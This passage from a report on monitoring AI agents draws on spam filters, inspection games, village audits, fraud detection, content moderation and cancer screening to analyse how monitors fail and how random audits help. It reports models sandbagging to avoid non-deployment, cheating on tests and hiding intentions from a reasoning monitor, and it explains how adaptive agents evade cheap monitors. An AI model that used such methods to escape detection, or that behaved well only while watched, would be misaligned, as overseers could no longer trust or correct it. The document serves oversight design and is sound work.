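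Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In these results, blocking a legitimate email counts as ten times as bad as letting a spam email through.

| Filter and spammer | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer adds words | 481 | 2 |
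| Filter designed for added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spammer substitutes synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter designed for synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The redesigned filters allow for the chance that an innocent-looking email began as more obvious spam. They also blocked fewer legitimate emails, because spammers who adapt rarely send undisguised spam. An email that looks like undisguised spam is therefore more likely to be legitimate.

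This recovery depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the filter's designers knew exactly how the spammer would choose a disguise. When the two sides kept taking turns, the game with added words never settled. Words that the spammer used as a disguise soon appeared in so much spam that the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, they came to look innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels.

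The spammer example suggests that a monitor should check evidence that an agent can't easily fake. An agent can easily reword its closing message, but it would struggle to make a customer database show a refund that it never issued. Adaptation should therefore weaken a check of the database less than a check of the message.

Monitors that use little compute lose much of their accuracy under deliberate evasion, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Even the best model's score on SLEIGHT-Bench suggests that strong monitors can be evaded too. The problem may be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

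### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in arms control and the auditing of nuclear material. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Inspectors can't check everything, so they have to choose where to look, and the other party may anticipate their choice.

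Suppose there are two teams of agents, and reviewers can read all of one team's work each day. If the reviewers alternate between teams, an opponent who knows the schedule can act through the team not being reviewed that day and never be caught. If they toss a coin each morning instead, they do the same amount of review, but each team has a 50% chance of being reviewed, and knowing the procedure doesn't help the opponent avoid it. A fixed monitor has the same weakness as the schedule, because an opponent who knows its rules can predict its verdict.

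Random selection can also make misconduct a bad bet. Let G be what the opponent gains from undetected misconduct and L what the opponent loses if reviewers detect it. Reviewers read a share a of runs and recognise a share r of the bad ones. Misconduct stops paying when a × r × L is greater than (1 − a × r) × G, which simplifies to

a × r > G / (G + L).

If an agent would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. To reach that chance, reviewers who recognise 90% of the bad runs they read would have to read about 11% of all runs. If the gain were four times as large and the penalty the same, they would have to read about 34%, so the audit rate should be higher where the agent has more to gain from misconduct.

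If audits deter all misconduct, they find nothing, and the developer is tempted to stop paying for them. By the earlier rule, a $10 review that might prevent $2,000 of damage is worth its price only if at least one run in 180 is bad, assuming a 90% chance of recognizing a bad run. Below that rate, a cost-conscious developer stops auditing, and misconduct becomes worthwhile again. The developer can escape this cycle by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*.

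### A minimum chance of detection

Suppose an agent has adapted so well that the cheap monitor flags only 10% of its bad runs. Reviewers read everything the monitor flags and recognise 90% of the bad runs they read, so they detect 9% of the agent's attempts. The developer then starts to audit a random 5% of unflagged runs. If d is the monitor's detection rate, the chance of detecting one attempt becomes

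r × (d + (1 − d) × a) = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 13%.

The chance of detecting at least one of 20 independent attempts rises from 85% to 94%. The audits matter more as the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor.

| Bad runs that the cheap monitor flags | One attempt, no audits | One attempt, 5% audits | 20 attempts, no audits | 20 attempts, 5% audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 73% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
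| 10% | 9% | 13% | 85% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 17% | 67% |
| None | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 60% |

Even an agent that the cheap monitor never flags has a 4.5% chance of being detected in each bad run. This minimum is r × a, the share of runs that reviewers audit times the share of audited bad runs they recognise. It doesn't depend on the cheap monitor's score, so an agent can't lower it by learning to score well. The developer should draw the audit sample after the runs have finished, so that the agent can't behave differently in the runs that reviewers will read.

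An agent can still lower the minimum chance of detection by producing work that reviewers misjudge. If they recognise only 30% of its bad runs, that chance falls to 1.5% per attempt and 26% over 20 attempts. The 26% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. If reviewers always recognise nine kinds of misconduct but never a tenth, an agent that settles on the tenth can repeat it indefinitely.

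For the developer with a million runs a day, a 5% audit would add about 50,000 reviews a day, which would cost roughly $500 with a one-cent model judge and $500,000 with human reviewers. If the developer had only 500 human reviews a day and spent them all on audits, the minimum chance of detection would be 0.045% per attempt, or 0.9% over 20 attempts.

Random audits still do little to protect against a single irreversible act. At a 13% detection rate, reviewers miss 87% of attempts to erase a customer database and discover the other 13% only after the data is gone. The developer needs a monitor that can block the deletion, a backup, or an agent without permission to delete the data.

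### Audits of Indonesian road projects

Audits can change people's conduct before an auditor arrives. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. A typical village received about $8,800, and the government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages and told their officials, after the award but before construction, that government auditors would definitely check their projects.

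To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate for each road with what officials said they had spent. Some material disappears even in honest construction, so the researchers also built four short test roads to find out how much.

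The threat of an audit cut missing spending from roughly 28% of the total to just under 20%. The engineers took their measurements before the main round of audits, so most of the change must have come from officials expecting to be audited. In a first round, auditors had visited one village in each participating subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real.

Even when officials knew auditors were coming, they could not account for almost a fifth of the money. Olken suggests this was partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, not proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, though auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could shame the officials. More project jobs also went to officials' relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to a form the audits were less likely to expose.

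Adding more observers had less effect. In a separate part of the experiment, hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and the overall reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the prospect of an audit. However, it compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so it does not test unpredictable audits at a low rate. Raising the rate from 4% to 10%, for example, could have anything from a negligible to a substantial effect.

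### Would the threat of an audit deter an AI agent?

Some AI models reason about whether anyone is watching. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, examines cases in which models think about how someone will grade or oversee their work. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, the model considered breaking an instruction not to use code, noted that the record would show the violation, and decided to comply.

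Models can respond to consequences too. In the test with the instruction not to use code, o3 also learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. The finished model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, mainly by underperforming on purpose, and its reasoning suggests that the consequences were at least part of the motive for this deception. In other cases, concern about deployment might deter a model from misconduct that could lead the developer to withdraw it.

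Other results suggest that awareness of oversight is not enough to change how often a model misbehaves. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, it reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Models also rarely write out such reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of the internal coding conversations it sampled.

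In many bad runs, the agent isn't weighing risks, so a threat wouldn't change what it does. The agent that special-cased the tax test may just have learned that passing tests earns a reward. An agent that does weigh risks may have little to lose, because many agents retain nothing from one run to the next, whereas an official remembers a public humiliation. In the formula above, if L is zero, the agent expects to gain from misconduct unless detection is certain. The case for deterrence is stronger for the people who direct agents, since they can lose an account or face prosecution.

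Deterrence could also produce good behaviour that lasts only while the agent believes someone is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where privacy rules limit data storage. The model might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that nobody will log its actions, and then misbehave.

Finding and correcting a fault doesn't depend on what the agent believes. It can also do more good with AI agents than with village officials, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model and one correction can change them all. In the example with 5% audits, about seven bad runs go undetected on average before reviewers detect the first one. If they can find and remove its cause, the attempts stop.

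OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes corrections of this kind. While training a model, researchers found two ways of cheating that had spread to nearly all of its programming tasks. They fixed the bugs that allowed the cheating, and it became much less frequent. The model could no longer cheat in those ways, whatever it knew about the monitor.

### Penalising what the monitor finds

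A developer could instead use the monitor in reinforcement learning, by lowering the agent's reward when the monitor flags its behaviour. Training would then discourage flagged behaviour, which isn't quite the same as bad behaviour.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags it. The model passes honestly in 40% of attempts and can always pass by cheating. The monitor flags 95% of open cheating, 5% of concealed cheating and 1% of honest work.

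| Behaviour | Average reward with a 1-point penalty | Average reward with a 15-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Open cheating | 0.05 | −13.25 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.95 | 0.25 |

With the smaller penalty, training shifts the model from open cheating to concealed cheating. Honest work earns more reward than concealed cheating only when the penalty exceeds 15 points, and at that level false alarms cut the reward for honest work by more than a third. If the monitor flagged concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty would make honest work earn more.

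In 2025 experiments, OpenAI researchers lowered an agent's reward whenever its written reasoning led a model judge to suspect cheating. The agent cheated less often than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks honestly, but the judge could detect almost none of the remaining cheating because the agent had learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. The judge read only the reasoning, so a monitor that also read the agent's actions might have caught more. Even so, the developer would have lost a valuable source of evidence in exchange for a modest improvement in behavior. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to written reasoning.

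The company's stated policy is to keep its monitors' verdicts out of individual training rewards. OpenAI separately addresses how to monitor agents without encouraging them to conceal their behavior or evade detection. Under this kind of policy, a developer can still use what the monitors find to repair a flawed task, restrict an agent's permissions or hold back a model.

Those uses can also favour concealment, but much more weakly. A yes-or-no verdict on each of a million training runs supplies up to a million bits of information about what the monitor flags, while choosing the version with the fewest flags from eight finished models supplies at most three. The pressure can still build up, though. OpenAI warns in its work on metagaming that if developers turn misconduct caught in deployment into tests, then improve their models until the models pass, they may keep selecting models that behave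 well only when watched.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had been able to see models' written reasoning during training and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge, easily measured effect on the graders. But an effect too small for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have seriously damaged the ability to monitor those models through their reasoning.

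A developer that does penalise flagged runs therefore needs a measure that isn't used in training. Random audits can provide one if their verdicts don't affect the rewards. In the example with ten kinds of shortcut, the improvement was 90% as measured by the monitor's flags, but a large enough audit would have measured it as 72%.

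## What have fraud detection, content moderation and cancer screening shown?

Developers have monitored AI agents for only a few years. Banks, social media platforms and hospitals have spent much longer combining quick checks on everything with close review of a few cases, and some of them later find out what they missed.

### Card fraud

A card payment must be approved or declined within milliseconds, but checking whether it was genuine may take a phone call. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a five-layer system modelled on one their industrial partner uses every day.

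| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Terminal | Checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active |
| Blocking rules | Refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent |
| Scoring rules | Score approved payments using patterns that investigators wrote down |
| Trained model | Estimates the probability that each approved payment is fraudulent |
| Investigators | Phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments |

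Only the first two layers can stop a payment. The blocking rules must be fast and raise very few false alarms, so they use little information. The scoring rules and the model run after approval and can compare a payment with the customer's habits, such as average spending or the location of the last purchase.

The researchers tested several versions of the model on more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the larger of their two datasets, customers made about 185,000 payments a day. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, so they judged each model by the payments it scored highest.

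Investigators' labels arrived the same day but covered only the cards they had checked. In the main tests, labels for all other payments arrived a week later. By then, customers had disputed some of those payments, and the system treated the rest as genuine.

| Labels used to train the model | AUROC | Alerted payments that were fraudulent | Compromised cards among 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts only | 0.87 | 73% | 32 |
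| Week-old labels only | 0.94 | 57% | 25 |
| Both, in two separate models whose scores are averaged | 0.94 | 77% | 37 |
| Correct labels for all recent payments (impossible in practice) | 0.96 | 63% | 30 |

The last column is lower than the one before it because thieves often use a stolen card several times. With the averaged scores, a flagged payment was about 320 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment picked at random.

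The model with the highest AUROC produced worse alerts than the one with the lowest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a model trained on all payments learns mostly from ordinary ones, while training on investigators' verdicts helps a model separate fraud from genuine payments that look risky. Mixing both kinds of label in one training set loses much of this benefit, because the week-old labels vastly outnumber the verdicts. Of the alerts from the model trained on the mixed set, 61% were correct.

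Investigators' verdicts are a skewed sample because they cover only what the model had already flagged as suspicious. The researchers tried a standard correction that gives more weight to the kinds of payment investigators rarely see. It reduced the share of correct alerts from 73% to 68% in one dataset and to 59% in the other, partly because it gave the least weight to the riskiest payments. They also had to use a different version of the learning algorithm, which may explain some of the drop. This kind of weighting can give an unbiased estimate of how common fraud is but still produce a worse list of cards to check.

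Random audits would supply unbiased labels, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. A card issuer can manage without such audits because customers eventually report much of the fraud it missed, though this takes time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that one real system blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day.

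Fraud also changes before the labels arrive. With a 15-day delay, a model that was never retrained found 23 compromised cards per 100 checks. Retraining it daily on the late labels raised this only to 24, while the pair of models that also used fresh verdicts found 38. In a test that simulated a sudden change by joining data from months far apart, the pair's results fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model trained only on late labels.

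A developer of AI agents can copy much of this by judging monitors on the runs that reviewers will open, retraining them on reviewers' latest verdicts, and keeping those verdicts separate from other labels. Sudden change is probably a bigger problem for agents than for card payments, because a new model can change the behaviour of every agent on the day it is released.

Banks learn about fraud from customers who report it, but developers of AI agents have no equally reliable source, because users often don't notice an agent's misconduct. If a developer treated every run without a complaint as harmless, it would train its monitor to ignore the best-hidden misconduct. Harm from card fraud is also easier to reverse, because the bank can block the card and usually refund the money.

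### Money laundering

Banks also scan payments for signs of money laundering, but they rarely learn whether an alert was right. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, shows that few alerts led to any visible interest from officials.

| Stage, in 2017 | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that banks reviewed | About 16 million | 100% |
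| Suspicious activity reports that banks filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports that led to an inquiry by law enforcement | About 26,000 | 0.16% |

The last row extrapolates from the banks that keep records of inquiries. The median bank among them received inquiries on 4% of its reports, and the table applies that rate to all 19 banks. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of useful reports may be higher. The industry has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful.

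The banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work, or $3,750 for each suspicious activity report. That figure overstates the cost of a report because the money also paid for other duties, including filing 5.2 million reports on large cash transactions. A simple rule requires a cash report whenever a customer deposits more than $10,000. On average, only 0.44% of the cash reports led to an inquiry.

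The cash rule also shows how people adapt to a fixed threshold. To avoid a report, some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones, which is known as structuring. Banks then had to look for structuring too, and it accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alerts by type.

According to a government analysis cited by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, doubling both reporting thresholds in 2018 would have reduced the number of cash reports banks filed by 65% and the number of suspicious activity reports by 21%. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing the information. Without a record of which reports had helped a case, it was hard to show how useful the lost reports would have been.

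*Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the US Senate in 2018, presents the banking industry's explanation. Bank examiners do not know which reports helped to catch criminals, so they grade banks on what they can count, such as the number of alerts and reports. This gives banks good reason to report anything doubtful.

The same could happen with AI agents if regulators or managers judged a monitoring team by the share of runs it reads or the number of alerts it raises. But unlike a bank, a developer can follow an alert all the way to the final decision. If it records the outcome of every escalated run and reports it to the people who set each stage's threshold, they can learn which of that stage's alerts were useful.

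When the banks screened payments and customers against US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, which is far lower than any base rate considered so far. Some banks found none. A bank that finds none can't tell from its own alerts whether there was nothing to find or its check doesn't work. Planting test cases would help it find out, and would also help a developer watching for an extremely rare kind of sabotage.

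### Content moderation

Large social media platforms run classifiers that remove some posts automatically and send others to human moderators. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) compares the moderators' queue to triage in an emergency room, with the most harmful cases first. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since started using language models to take posts out of the queue when the models classify them, with high confidence, as breaking no rule.

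Some platforms automate most content removals. In the first half of 2026, TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Drecksler (2026). It had 41% fewer moderators for the region than in October 2024.

#### Estimating what is left

For years, platforms publicised the share of removed posts that their systems had found before any user complained. For hate speech on Facebook, this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Facebook (2021) itself pointed out that the figure does not measure what its systems miss. If users stopped reporting posts, the share would rise to 100% without any improvement in detection.

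Facebook estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It takes a sample of views and has people label the content that was seen (Facebook, 2019). A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The estimate includes posts that no system flagged, that moderators wrongly cleared, or that people saw before Facebook removed them.

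Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, makes such estimates daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it samples popular and risky-looking content more heavily and then corrects for this, much as in the earlier example with three score bands. At the same labelling cost, using risk scores as well as views made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as large. A language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy, enough to detect a change of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

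Because violations are rare, false positives are the main weakness of the model's labels. So when the estimated violation rate suddenly rises, Pinterest has the model relabel the same items and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the increase as real.

Pinterest also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports. People may not report content they went looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to show a trend.

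A developer could use nearly the same method for agents, weighting each run by how much damage the agent's permissions would let it do instead of by views. A run with access to a production database might count a thousand times as much as one that summarises a meeting. The result would estimate the share of dangerous access that agents misuse, which matters more than the share of bad runs.

#### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

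The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports to follow a common template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures of eight platforms. The table shows six of the platforms, with recall labelled "detection rate", this report's usual term.

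| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | Share of test items that must have been violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No share fits |

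Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Because nearly everything people post is harmless, a classifier can miss half of all violations, as Facebook's does, and still be almost perfectly accurate.

The last column follows from the other three. For each violating item in a test, a classifier makes (1 − d) errors by missing violations and d × (1 − p) / p errors by flagging harmless items, where d is the detection rate and p the precision. The violating share is therefore

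(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − d) + d × (1 − p) / p].

The results suggest that the platforms measured different things. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary posts, and TikTok's with a test on items that almost all broke the rules. TikTok's 93.8% may cover only content that some system had already flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't show that TikTok misses less than Facebook. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same set of items. They may be averages over countries, since Snapchat reported by country.

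YouTube's 0.15% probably also reflects how the measure is defined. Taken literally, it would mean that automated moderation misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, while the figure for YouTube's ads is 99.96%. A change of definition may also explain why TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, just before the common template.

Appeals provide evidence from outside the platforms' own tests. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. This isn't the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong. Appeals also reveal only mistaken removals, since users whose violating posts stay up have no reason to complain.

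AI developers face the same imbalance. Users will complain when a blocking monitor interrupts honest work, but few will report a bad run that it allowed. A developer that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient. When developers publish detection rates, readers need to know which runs were tested and how many were bad, or they will be comparing figures as different as Facebook's and TikTok's.

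#### Meta looks for less

In January 2025, Meta reduced the coverage of its content moderation. It kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and it required more confidence before removing a post.

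Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, worried about relying on users to report problems such as bullying and self-harm (Fortune, 2025). At Pinterest, reports correlated weakly with prevalence, which gives some support to his concern.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the number of mistakes in the US had halved, and by the next quarter it was down by more than 75%.

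Meta's drop in mistakes does not necessarily mean its judgement improved, because it also removed far fewer posts. Halving removals would halve the mistakes even if the same proportion were wrong. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

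Precision is a better test of judgement. Meta estimates it by having people review a sample of removed posts, with two reviewers for some posts and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put global precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 implied 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved a lot or hardly at all.

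Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content changed more.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
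| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributes an increase in that quarter to the effort to reduce mistakes. So less enforcement let more violent content through, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the threefold rise it caused. The people labelling the samples changed how they worked midway through the experiment, and Meta planned to use AI in its prevalence estimates from 2026.

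Total prevalence can also hide harm that falls on a few people. A bullying post seen by ten classmates adds only ten views to billions, however much it hurts the person it targets.

Meta's case offers some support for reducing coverage of minor faults, since most of its published measures of harm changed little even though it removed far fewer posts. Deeper checks could also make up for some of the lost coverage. In the first half of 2026, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

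Meta's decision to have its classifiers look for fewer kinds of violation is weaker support for narrowing the monitoring of AI agents. Meta still had billions of users who could report what the classifiers no longer looked for, whereas an agent that works alone may have no witnesses. A post usually does its harm gradually as people see it, so removing it late still prevents some harm, but an agent can do all its damage in one step. Spammers and scammers adapt to moderation, but many rule-breakers don't know which rule they broke, and few study the classifiers.

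A developer that wants to reduce coverage can learn more than Meta did. It could turn a monitor off for a random half of low-risk runs, send samples from both halves to reviewers who don't know which half each run came from, and keep the reviewers' instructions the same. If it has to change the instructions, it can have reviewers relabel some old runs under the new ones to see how much of the difference comes from labelling.

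### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial made such a randomised comparison to test an automated monitor that set how much expert attention each case received. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, software assessed each woman's images and sent them to either one radiologist or two. It also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

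The trial could count missed cancers because some of them later caused symptoms. An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers. The counts in the next table are calculated from the rates and group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

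| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interim results also showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The standard was two readings per woman, so a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12, which means only about one woman in eight had a second reader.

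The trial was mainly designed to test whether this saving would lead to more missed cancers, and it probably did not. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, though the difference could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%.

The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group has about 420 on record and the other group about 355. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later in their group. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest could be cancers still undiagnosed in the other group, or cancers in the AI group that would never have caused symptoms.

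If the group without AI also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found 62% of them instead of 73.8%. Follow-up that misses cases, like a flawed review, can make a detection rate look too high. If a new monitor finds many more bad runs but the number of harmful incidents hardly changes, the monitor may mostly be finding faults that would have done little damage.

At least one human read every mammogram in the trial, and the software's score decided only whether there was a second reader. This protected women whose cancers the software had scored as low risk, but it also limited the reduction in reading work to half. The cascades described earlier save far more by leaving most runs unread after the first check, and the trial provides no evidence that this is safe.

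A developer could copy the arrangement by having a capable model, instead of a person, review every run first, and by using a score that takes little compute to decide which runs get a second review. The trial does not show how much of its success came from allocating readers this way, because the software also helped radiologists in the AI group find cancers.

Screening is easier than monitoring agents in several ways. About one woman in 137 in the trial had a recorded cancer, so bad cases were far more common than in the example with one bad run in 10,000. Mammograms all show the same part of the body in a standard form, while agents' runs may contain anything from tax code to travel bookings. A tumour also doesn't change its appearance in response to the software. A missed tumour can be fatal, but a later screening may still find it in time for treatment, whereas finding out later that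 an agent has published a secret can't undo the disclosure.

The trial's design applies to agent monitoring better than its detection rate does. A developer could assign runs at random to two monitoring arrangements and compare the harm that gets past each. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the developer would need about 7.8 million runs to include as many bad cases as the trial did. Agents that complete a million runs a day would take about eight days to produce that many. The developer would also need missed cases to come to light independently, as interval cancers do in screening. Someone will notice a deleted database, but many faked test results may never cause a visible problem.
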